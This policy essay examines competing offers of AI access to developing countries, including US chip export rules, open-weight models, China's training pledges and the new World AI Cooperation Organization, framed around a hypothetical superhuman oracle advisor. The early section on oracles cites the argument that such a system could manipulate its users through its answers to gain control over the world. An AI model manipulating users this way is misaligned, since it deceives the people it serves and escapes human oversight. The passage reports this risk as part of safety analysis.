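# Rival Offers of AI Access to the Global South, and What Exclusion Would Do to a Superhuman AI Advisor

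## What AI access is, and who now controls it

AI access is a country's ability to use artificial intelligence, run it on its own machines, train people who understand it, or help set its rules. The Global South is a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, with no fixed list of members. Most of these countries depend on foreigners for much of their AI access, and China, the United States, European governments and the United Nations now compete to supply it.

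The competition bears on a harder question about systems more capable than today's. Suppose a few Western states jointly control an AI that answers questions better than any human expert. Zambia has no vote on how they run it and may not have an account. Its finance ministry wants to know how to restructure a foreign debt, and its creditors, who live in the countries that own the system, have already asked the AI. It is not obvious whether Zambia would turn to another supplier, as one might expect, or whether the Western system would be worse if it did.

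### The superhuman advisor

A superhuman advisor, or oracle AI in older usage, is a hypothetical AI that answers questions better than any human expert and does not act on its own. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle as an AI designed so that it can only answer questions. This restriction is meant to make the AI safer, since a system that cannot move money or run a laboratory has fewer ways to do damage, but the protection is incomplete. They argue that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through their answers, and that a very intelligent one might succeed.

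No group of states owns such a system. A consortium is a group of states that jointly own or govern an AI system and decide who may use it. A rival consortium would be a second such group, serving the states that the first leaves out or dissatisfies.

A machine that only answers questions can still give power to those who have access to it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small game. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and two players each pick one place to search. If exactly one of them picks correctly, that player takes everything; otherwise they split it. Without advice, each can expect half. If an oracle tells one player where the treasure is, that player always picks correctly and the other does so half the time, so the informed player's expected share rises to three quarters and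 the other's falls to one quarter. If the oracle tells both, each can again expect half.

The whole gain came from the other player's ignorance. In a contest like this one, the valuable thing to control is who gets answers. A debt negotiation is partly such a contest. Most questions are not, and Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because they allow exact definitions, not because they think most of life is zero-sum. A ministry that asks how to stop a crop disease loses nothing when its neighbour asks too. Exclusion would harm that ministry simply by leaving it without the answer.

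An owner could also decide which subjects the advisor will discuss, and could read the questions. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman to distinguish two powers of a state at the hub of a network, the power to cut others off and the power to watch the traffic. Both would apply to an advisor. If a government asked how long its currency reserves would last, the owner could learn a good deal about those reserves from the question.

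There are still reasonable grounds for limiting who can use an advisor. Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of zero-sum games, an advisor that gives everyone the same public answer cannot tell a defender all she needs without also telling an equally capable attacker all he needs. Screening users beforehand is one way to avoid this problem. As they note, developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) already do something like this when they give approved parties first access. Any real system also has limited capacity, so somebody has to choose whom it serves. An advisor open to everyone is therefore not obviously the safe option, and critics of exclusion have to say who should choose the users and by what rules.

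### Five kinds of access

A government that offers "AI access" may be offering any of five things, some of which are much easier to take back than others.

The supply of chips for computing power depends on export controls, which require a government licence before anyone supplies a technology to foreigners. A government can change these rules in days. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department sees a higher than normal risk that buyers in these countries will divert the chips. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note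 from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the department filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. The rule does not ban exports, and chips already in a São Paulo data centre keep working. But chips age quickly, and a Brazilian owner now needs US permission to get more.

Most people use AI through a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, which runs on its owner's computers and is reached over the internet. Nothing on the list can be withdrawn more quickly. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to disable two Claude models for all users worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that an administrative order can end such access at any time, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy. They also regard the leading AI companies as commercially fragile, and an owner's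 business troubles could end access too.

An open-weight model is different because the user holds a copy. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run its weights, the numbers set by training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is an open-weight model. The owner of a hosted model receives each question and can log it, refuse it or close the account, whereas a ministry that downloads a model can keep its questions on its own machines. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls this a sovereignty advantage because sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer cannot revoke access.

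Developers of open-weight models cannot cut off users, even criminals, and users can retrain the models until their safeguards are gone. The panel rates these developers' ability to limit misuse as almost nil. It rates owners of closed models as the most able to limit misuse, but judges even their ability insufficient.

A country that has a model's weights still depends on others. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that data centres in most countries lack the processors for advanced models. Smaller models will run on ordinary servers, but a ministry that rents a foreign cloud to run a large one again depends on a host, though a different one. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but the producer or its government can withhold the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the capacity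 to run them, instead of relying on a download site to stay open.

A consortium that owned a superhuman advisor would very probably host it, because publishing the weights would end its control over who could use it. The UN panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models in any case. Hosted models are therefore the closer analogy. Open-weight models matter more as an alternative that excluded states could get elsewhere.

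Training people takes a long time, but they keep their skills even if a sponsor cancels future intakes. The panel's examples include joint doctoral programmes that pair a leading university with a partner university. A country is more likely to lose the benefit because graduates move to places with better pay and computing. Training is part of what diplomats call capacity-building, which is help with the skills, institutions, data and equipment a country needs to use and govern AI. Governments strongly want this help. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of all 193 member states, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

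That leaves a vote on the rules, which every state has in the General Assembly, whatever its computing power. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) records that on 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. No single government can cancel such a vote overnight, but it can let the vote lose influence, because mandates expire (the panel's members serve for three years) and the states that own the technology can make their decisions elsewhere. A vote's effect is also limited by the powers of the body concerned, and this panel writes scientific assessments and does not grant or withdraw access to AI.

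### Where the computing power is

The panel's figures show how few countries have the means to withdraw AI access from others. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. That last 10% includes Europe and Japan, so the share left for Africa, Latin America and most of Asia is smaller still. The figures count known machines by location, so they miss secret ones and do not show who rents time on the others. A firm in Lagos may well use American processors, but on American terms. Renting nearer home is often impossible. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors on which AI runs.

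Model development follows the same pattern. According to the United Nations panel, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. Private firms made 91% of these models, so company managers make many decisions about access and safeguards before any government does. Even the two leading countries depend on companies elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML dominates the supply of machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

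The panel holds that the AI divide is a matter of capacity to influence how AI develops as well as of use, so more accounts alone would not close it. It counts infrastructure, talent and competent public administration as parts of that capacity. It cites an estimate by the UN's trade and development body that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The panel warns that a country that relies on foreign models and clouds may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards, its safeguards and how well it fits local needs. For example, models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text, and safeguards may not suit a mobile-money fraud carried out in an East African language. A Kenyan user with an account can report the problem but cannot make the developer fix it.

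Exclusion from an advisor would likewise come in degrees. A state might have accounts but no vote on how the advisor is run, or a vote but only a small quota of questions. There is no reason to expect states to react the same way to both.

### The argument in three links

The argument against exclusion is that shutting developing states out of a Western-controlled advisor would make them realign towards a rival consortium, which would make the advisor less legitimate and less safe. If states would not realign, the claims about legitimacy and safety lose their support. No advisor consortium exists, so all the evidence comes from imperfect analogies. For example, today's frontier models can also act for their users, which an advisor by definition does not do.

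Woodward and Rogoyski argue that coercion encourages countries to realign, and they cite satellite navigation as an example. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. China built BeiDou, Russia restored GLONASS, and Europe, though an American ally, built Galileo, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI, that allies whom Washington shut out of its project might have a credible alternative in a joint project without it.

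But Europe, Russia and China could pay for satellites, while Zambia would have to join a system that others had built, on their terms. Gomes's version of the claim fits poorer states better. He expects demand to move to providers outside Western rules when access is restricted without a governed alternative. States can also move toward Western rules. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for closeness to the AI frontier.

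Good evidence for realignment would be states that lost Western access, or never had it, and then moved their purchases, data and votes to a rival while similar states with access did not. Signatures alone are weak evidence, because a government may well want to join both sides' groupings. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and 24 signatories of Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. If states hedge by keeping ties with both powers to avoid depending on either, that would count against this part of the argument. So would a state that joined the rival before anyone had excluded it, or one that made concessions to regain Western access.

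Legitimacy is an institution's right to have its decisions respected, whether or not people do respect them. Much of the writing on shared AI projects is about whether they would look legitimate. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body to develop advanced AI, relies on open membership so that the world will see the body as a global effort. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that an adversary would have more trouble portraying a joint project as illegitimate and unilateral. Neither point settles whether the body would be legitimate.

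A defender of the argument also needs to explain what realignment adds. If the advisor's owners wrong Zambia by denying it a say in matters that affect it, they wrong it whether or not it then joins a rival. Perhaps a consortium can no longer claim to act for the world when much of the world has turned to rivals. Evidence that institutions lost a well-founded claim to authority, and not merely popularity, after dissatisfied states set up a competitor would support this. It would count against this if outsiders had good reason to accept the decisions of institutions with few members, or if a rival gave excluded states a voice and so weakened their complaint.

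Safety is more complicated, because only some of the proposed mechanisms concern the advisor itself. A race with a rival might lead the Western owners to test their system less, which would make the advisor less safe. A rival system with poor safeguards would make the world less safe without changing the advisor. The owners would also lose leverage, because a state with another supplier has less need to accept their conditions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering safe technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also treats shared AI resources as an incentive for states behind the frontier.

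Yet exclusion also keeps some attackers out, which is the use of screening that Mattsson and colleagues describe. A second advisor might even help, because if an oracle can manipulate its users through its answers, a ministry that can ask a separately built system the same question has some chance of noticing. Proof that developers cut their testing because a competitor was close, or that users who lost access moved to models with less supervision, would support the safety claim. It would be weaker if developers maintained their safety practices under competition, or if one side's researchers found and published faults in the other side's models.

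## China's 2025 Action Plan and its training offers

China began courting developing countries on AI well before the American restrictions of 2026. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for the countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is a short list of principles. It calls for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system, and for developing countries to have more say in the rules. It also calls for developers to share AI on open-source terms, and it opposes "exclusive groups" and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. China was objecting partly on its own behalf, since it was the main target of American chip controls.

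In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote. No government, including the United States, insisted on one. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, counts 143 member states that co-sponsored or supported the resolution. They risked little, because it required no government to spend anything. It covers only non-military AI, and in it member states "encourage" one another to offer training, research centres and technology on mutually agreed terms. The only task with a deadline went to the Secretary-General, who had to report on developing countries' difficulties at the Assembly's eightieth session, within existing resources.

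In September 2024, China followed the resolution with a more definite capacity-building plan. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that China promised ten AI training and seminar projects for developing countries by the end of 2025. China also proposed a Group of Friends for AI capacity-building at the UN, which it now chairs with Zambia. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the group's size at eighty countries and UN entities. (Basu also credits the group with tabling the July resolution, which cannot be quite right if China proposed the group two months later.) The group holds events about AI and does not supply AI itself, but it gives Zambia a leading role, whereas Zambia would have no vote on the imagined Western advisor.

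### The thirteen points

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The conference adopted a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has thirteen points but no sums, deadlines or quantities. It is addressed to "all parties", so it would have been unclear who was responsible for keeping even a firm promise.

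Points 4 and 7 of the Action Plan concern infrastructure. The plan calls for more clean power, networks, data centres and computing power, a unified standard for computing power, and joint standards for AI's energy and water use. It also calls for helping the Global South get and use AI. It does not specify who would build the data centres, where they would be, or who would own them.

Point 6 combines privacy protection with freer cross-border data flows, and proposes only to "explore" a global platform for sharing data. Point 5, on open source, is more detailed and covers cross-border developer communities, common safety guidelines and shared technical documentation. But the open flow it describes is limited to "non-sensitive" technology, and the plan doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive. Beijing could therefore stop a company from publishing a model's weights without departing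 from the plan.

Point 8 covers standards and supports the existing international bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union. Point 10 covers safety through risk assessment, regulation tiered by risk, testing, and shared information about threats. These are sensible aims that safety researchers in any country would recognise, but the plan sets no test that a model must pass and no body to run one. Points 1, 2, 3 and 9 are about using AI more widely in industry and public services. Point 9 also includes regular safety assessments of AI in public services, but it doesn't define "regular", so no one can check whether the commitment is met. Point 13 encourages companies and think tanks to talk to each other.

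Two of the plan's points contain something an observer can check, while the other eleven state aims. Point 11 supports the creation of two UN bodies, the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both now exist, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, but an observer cannot verify how much China had to do with this. Point 12, on capacity-building, encourages leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories, run training programmes, build datasets together and recognise one another's safety assessments. Anyone could count the laboratories, but the text gives no number or date, so no count could show that a country had failed to deliver.

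### The promises of July 2026

A year later, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He said China would also develop AI application centres with six regional groupings: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. China would also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

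The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued its own action plan that day. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists eight areas: data, computing power, open source, applications, talent, rules and standards, safety governance, and AI for the common good. Most of this is familiar from 2025. "Inclusive access" to computing power would matter most to countries that have almost none, but Xinhua's summary gives no quantity, price or date. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) treats the plan as WAICO's to-do list, although the plan does not name WAICO.

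Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years, or 1,000 a year. His speech doesn't list the eligible countries, but 130 is a reasonable round number, close to the size of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN. Divided evenly, each country would get seven or eight places a year, or about 38 over the five years. If a typical course lasts two weeks, 38 places amount to roughly a year and a half of one person's time.

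Eight officials a year is very little for Nigeria or Indonesia, but in the Solomon Islands it might well be most of the people in government who work on AI. The promise is still small compared with other Chinese training. Yao reports that Huawei has agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young Peruvians, four times Xi's total in a single country. According to Shanghai Daily's *China to provide 100,000 training opportunities for Asian, African countries*, Xi once promised Asia and Africa twenty times as many places as he now offers in AI, also within five years, though that training was not specifically in AI.

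### What China has delivered

The July promises are less than five months old, so it is too early to call them kept or broken. Earlier courses give some idea of what a "place" means. Yao reports that a workshop in Shanghai in October 2025 had 38 participants from 21 countries. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026) describes a smaller course, also in Shanghai, from 11 to 25 April 2026, with 21 participants from 12 countries, including Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda. At 21 to 38 people a course, China would have to run 27 to 48 courses a year to fill 1,000 places.

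The April course had 18 lecturers. Their topics included AI in steelmaking, healthcare robotics, seismic exploration and the business model of AI smartphones, and an associate dean of Fudan's School of Marxism discussed China's governance model. Participants visited Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. The course sounds like a decent introduction to Chinese AI and the firms that sell it, but less like preparation for running a downloaded model on a ministry's own servers, the skill that would do most to reduce a country's dependence on foreign hosts.

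China may have held the ten courses it promised by the end of 2025, but the evidence is incomplete. Yao describes the October workshop as the third in its series, so the ten would have to include courses outside it, and Yao's chapter on Chinese practice doesn't give a total number of courses. More have followed since. Xinhua Silk Road's *China-ASEAN experts discuss frontier AI development, governance* (2026) reports on a training programme in Kuala Lumpur in January, and an essay in China Daily (2026) mentions new courses for ASEAN, Central Asian and Arab countries, without giving headcounts.

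Money is harder to trace than people because Xi attached no budget to his promises. Yao does cite Tencent Cloud's announcement that it would invest more than $150 million in Saudi Arabia, but this is a company's investment in a rich country and is weak evidence of what Beijing will spend on poor ones.

There are more finished projects than the vague plans would suggest. In September 2025 a joint Chinese-Lao effort released LaoAI, a language model trained on Lao texts. By April 2026, on Yao's figures, China had deployed MAZU in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and more than 40 countries were using it through the cloud. Poor countries lack services like these. But Yao's list of "international public goods" also includes ordinary business, such as driverless lorries at the English port of Felixstowe and an AI system that China's State Grid uses on power lines its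 own subsidiary operates in Brazil.

Yao, who lectured on the April course, is not an independent source either, but concedes that some platforms and projects have yet to be proven in operation. Nearly all the evidence of delivery comes from Chinese institutions, and most of it consists of attendance figures and launches. More useful evidence would show whether a Rwandan official wrote a better procurement rule after going home, or whether a MAZU warning reached a village in time.

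### Motives and old projects under new names

Beijing says it is acting because AI is a public good that a responsible major country should help to spread. Xi spoke of preventing "new historical injustice in AI". Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, said at the October workshop that AI should not become a privilege of the wealthy or the powerful, according to the Shanghai government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). Chinese officials also describe China as a developing country helping others. Yao is more open about what China gets in return, and expects infrastructure projects to bring China's interests and those of developing countries closer together.

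Outside observers emphasize what China stands to gain. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as an opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Basu expects Beijing to combine training and infrastructure with diplomacy at the UN to spread a state-centred approach to governing AI. These readings are compatible with the official one, because a government can want Pakistan to have flood warnings and also want its vote.

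Another criticism is that little of this is new. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, Veronika Blablová sees WAICO as mostly a container for AI activities that China already carries out bilaterally. She is writing about the organisation, but her description also fits the July promises fairly well. China Daily reported the opening of a China-ASEAN centre for AI applications in September 2025, ten months before Xi promised one. The BRICS centre dates from January 2025. China had also passed Xi's target of 30 countries for MAZU before he announced it, if cloud use counts, though only seven countries had fully deployed it.

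The training places may have an earlier version too. *China pioneers Digital South project in interests of tech equality* (Zhou, 2025) reports that in December 2025 China's aid agency promised the Global South 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy over five years. With 25 people each, a normal size for these courses, the programmes would provide exactly 5,000 places. The match could be a coincidence, and no official has equated the two promises, but adding them together could count the same places twice.

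Relabelled courses can still be useful, and some of the work is more recent. The Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) reports that representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed up to a network of capacity-building centres in July 2026. Xi's total also gives outsiders a commitment to hold China to, which the 2025 plan did not.

China was offering many of these projects before the American cut-offs of 2026, so exclusion did not necessarily drive the states that accept them to China. Accepting also does not require a break with the West. Yao advises China against clauses that would make partners cut their other ties, and Basu finds that developing countries use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without endorsing Beijing's wider programme. A Kenyan official could attend the Shanghai course and still use an American model at home.

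## The World AI Cooperation Organization

To join WAICO, a government has to sign a treaty, which is a more formal step than sending an official on a course in Shanghai. Thirty-eight governments had signed by the autumn of 2026, none of them a major Western power. If exclusion pushes states towards a rival, WAICO is an obvious place to look for signs of it.

WAICO is currently a forum, not a rival consortium. It is not publicly reported to have a model or data centre of its own, or any power to decide who may use one. Much of what it can become depends on rules that are hard to find.

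### From proposal to treaty

Li Qiang's proposal of 26 July 2025 became a treaty in just under a year. That autumn, Xi Jinping promoted the idea in South Korea at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

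Eight more governments signed within weeks, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day. 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a report by China's state television, shows that Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six signed through their embassies in Beijing. In August, The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, citing the South China Morning Post, put the total at 38 without naming the newcomers.

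曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a Xinhua dispatch, that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the same total, 38, on 9 November. Nine countries had joined in the first month, but apparently none joined in the nearly three months after that. Guo called all 38 "founding members", so countries did not have to attend the ceremony to earn the title.

The title also slightly overstates the case, because a signature doesn't usually bind a state to a treaty like this until its own authorities approve it. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and Guo said China was the first to do so. The legislature's decision, 全国人大常委会's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is one sentence long and does not describe the treaty's contents. Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November. Sostav.ru's *Правительство РФ одобрило создание международной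 организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) adds that the Russian Foreign Ministry must notify the Chinese government, which suggests China keeps the official record of who has joined. China and Russia are the only members known to have completed this step, though others may have done so with less publicity.

By early December there was no public sign that the agreement had entered into force or that the members had held a first meeting. It is unclear how many approvals the agreement needs, so two may be enough or far too few. The Next Web wrote in August that WAICO had set up its secretariat in Shanghai, but in November Guo was still talking about preparations and getting the organisation to work as a real entity. Most likely a small staff in Shanghai is preparing for an organisation that does not legally exist yet.

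### Who has joined

Like the treaty, a complete official list of members is hard to find. China's ministry names only five of the other countries that signed on 16 July. *China, Russia, Brazil, 26 other countries to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (Paulinus, 2026) names eleven founders, including China. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. An AI-generated summary of a report by Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, adds Ethiopia and Cameroon. Together these accounts identify 16 of the first 29 members, and the state television report names eight more.

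| Region | Known to have signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 | Founders of 16 July not identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | probably 5 |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 8 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | none |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica | none |

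The 38th member could be from any region. The figure for Asia is only probable because the regional counts don't add up. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists six countries by name, plus ten African and twelve Asian countries, which makes 28. The total would be 29 if the twelve Asian countries don't include China.

These accounts don't name eight of the ten African founders, so it is unclear whether Zambia, China's partner in the UN group on capacity-building, has joined. Nigeria probably hasn't, since Paulinus writes for a Nigerian newspaper and would presumably have mentioned it. It is also slightly unclear who signed for Russia. China's ministry lists Maxim Oreshkin, a Kremlin official, among the signatories, but ПРАЙМ's *Россия вошла в число учредителей Всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026), a report by a Russian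 state news agency, names the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, as Russia's signatory.

The non-members are easier to identify than the members, and they include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union countries. None of these accounts lists India as a member either, and Beijing would very likely have publicized the addition of the world's most populous country.

The members have little in common politically. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran are under heavy American sanctions, while Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies with close commercial ties to the United States. Serbia and Georgia are official candidates for EU membership. Kazakhstan has also joined an American-led AI initiative. Most members buy or borrow their AI from someone else, and China is the only one that could supply the others with frontier models on a large scale.

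Thirty-eight is also far fewer than the 143 states that, by Yao's count, backed China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building. This suggests that many governments that like China's language about AI and development are in no hurry to sign a treaty with China, though the comparison isn't quite fair because WAICO is only a few months old.

### What the agreement is known to contain

China's ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its members also commit to a people-centred approach and to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy.

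The Russian agency and RCC give a more practical list. The members want to widen access to AI technologies and services and to promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. WAICO's main functions are to align technical standards, make different systems work together, and support open-source development. Of the five kinds of AI access, open-source development relates to model weights, and standards relate to having a say over the rules. "Access to technologies and services" could also cover hosted models and computing power, but nobody has said how much of either would be provided.

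If Laos adopts a technical standard designed around Chinese systems, its ministries will find Chinese systems easier to buy and American ones harder to integrate. Interoperability could make it easier to change suppliers, because a ministry whose systems work with everyone's products can switch without starting again. A government that is hedging should want a good deal of interoperability and read any proposed standard closely.

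China's ministry refers to the purposes of the UN Charter, which under Article 1 include encouraging respect for human rights, while the Russian agency refers to the Charter's principles, which under Article 2 begin with the sovereign equality of states. The difference may only be loose paraphrase, but which part the treaty cites could matter if one member wanted to object to another's use of AI for surveillance. Either way, the reference gives the UN no authority over WAICO, which is outside the UN system.

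The full text of the agreement is hard to find in Chinese, Russian or English. A copy may accompany the Russian decree on the government's legal portal. The ministry, Xinhua and the Russian news agencies all leave out how members vote, who pays, what members must do, and how a state joins or leaves.

The voting rules would show whether a small member has any influence. If every state has an equal vote, Togo has as much say as China. If votes depend on contributions, China might be able to block anything it dislikes, and under consensus either country could. The founding articles of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2016, are public, so anyone can work out that China, with a little over a quarter of the votes, can block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. Nobody can yet make the same calculation for WAICO, so its claim to give the Global South a voice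 cannot be checked.

A budget would show what WAICO can do. An organisation with a few million dollars a year can hold meetings and publish guidelines, but it can't give Ethiopia computing power. Who provides the money also matters. If China pays for nearly everything, poor members pay little or nothing, but the staff may be reluctant to displease the government that funds them.

Members' duties are the part that matters most for safety. A commitment to promote safe AI could mean compulsory testing before a model's release or only an annual panel discussion. It would be useful to know whether members must report accidents, accept inspections or adopt common tests. The duties might also affect hedging. A promise not to join competing initiatives would be a problem for Kazakhstan, but without one, members give up little elsewhere by joining.

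Guo says that China welcomes more members, but that doesn't establish how states are admitted. If existing members can refuse newcomers, WAICO could itself shut states out, which is what Beijing objects to in the "exclusive groups" of others. The terms of withdrawal would show how much a state commits to by signing. Signing would be closer to a firm choice if a departing state owed several years of contributions than if it could leave at a month's notice.

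### How outsiders read it

UN Secretary-General Guterres warmly welcomed the organisation. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling it a "natural development" of the initiative that Xi announced in 2023. He argued that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. This is a good argument for including more countries, but it supports WAICO only in part, because the organisation's 38 members are about a fifth of the UN's 193 and his quoted remarks do not address how they will make decisions.

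An editorial in the scientific journal *Nature* goes further and urges governments to join. This advice has some merit, because states that join early can influence standards and procedures before they are settled. Several European governments made a similar bet in 2015, when they joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank against American advice. Outsiders can't easily tell how good a bet joining would be this time, but a government that China invites can presumably read the treaty before signing and is better placed to judge.

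Arindrajit Basu expects members to use WAICO to prepare common positions for UN forums. China's recent behaviour at the UN fits this. The Next Web reports that on 23 July, a week after the signing, China released a position paper on cyber governance built around "digital sovereignty", the idea that each state should choose its own path in digital technology. China took the paper to UN talks on information security in New York that week. Thirty-eight votes are too few to win a vote in the General Assembly, but a bloc that arrives with an agreed draft has an advantage over governments that are still working out their positions.

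Outsiders will also be able to check Basu's prediction. If he is right, members that used to disagree on digital questions should begin to vote together and sponsor the same resolutions. The members to watch are Brazil, Indonesia and Georgia, since Belarus and Cuba would very probably vote with China even without WAICO.

Michael Caster, of the free-expression group Article 19, worries that WAICO is a way to spread state control of information. There is some support for this, since members Iran, Vietnam and Belarus all censor the internet heavily. But they did so long before WAICO existed, and none of its announced functions concerns what people may read or write.

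Technical standards are the most likely route for the kind of influence Caster fears. China's rules for generative AI require a model's output to uphold "core socialist values", so being "safe" under Chinese regulation partly means giving politically acceptable answers. If WAICO adopted a similar safety standard, a member could import censorship along with protection against fraud, perhaps without meaning to. Standards that covered only matters such as file formats and cyber defence would be much less worrying. WAICO has not yet published a standard, so the extent of the risk is still unknown.

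Veronika Blablová offers a less dramatic reading, that WAICO mostly contains projects China already runs, and the July announcements fit it. Xi made his training offer on China's behalf, and he does not assign the money or the work to WAICO in any of the accounts of his speech. The clearest proposal for something new came from a member, Kazakhstan, whose president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a Central Asian regional office, according to the Caixin summary.

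Blablová's reading currently has the best evidence, partly because she is describing the present while Basu and Caster are making predictions. All three could be right, because a package of old projects can still acquire a staff, and a staff that meets the same 38 governments every year will probably find things for them to agree on.

### Is it a reaction to exclusion?

Pax Silica began in December 2025. Partner countries signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026, and the American cut-off of two Claude models came that month. All three came after Li's proposal, so they can't have prompted it.

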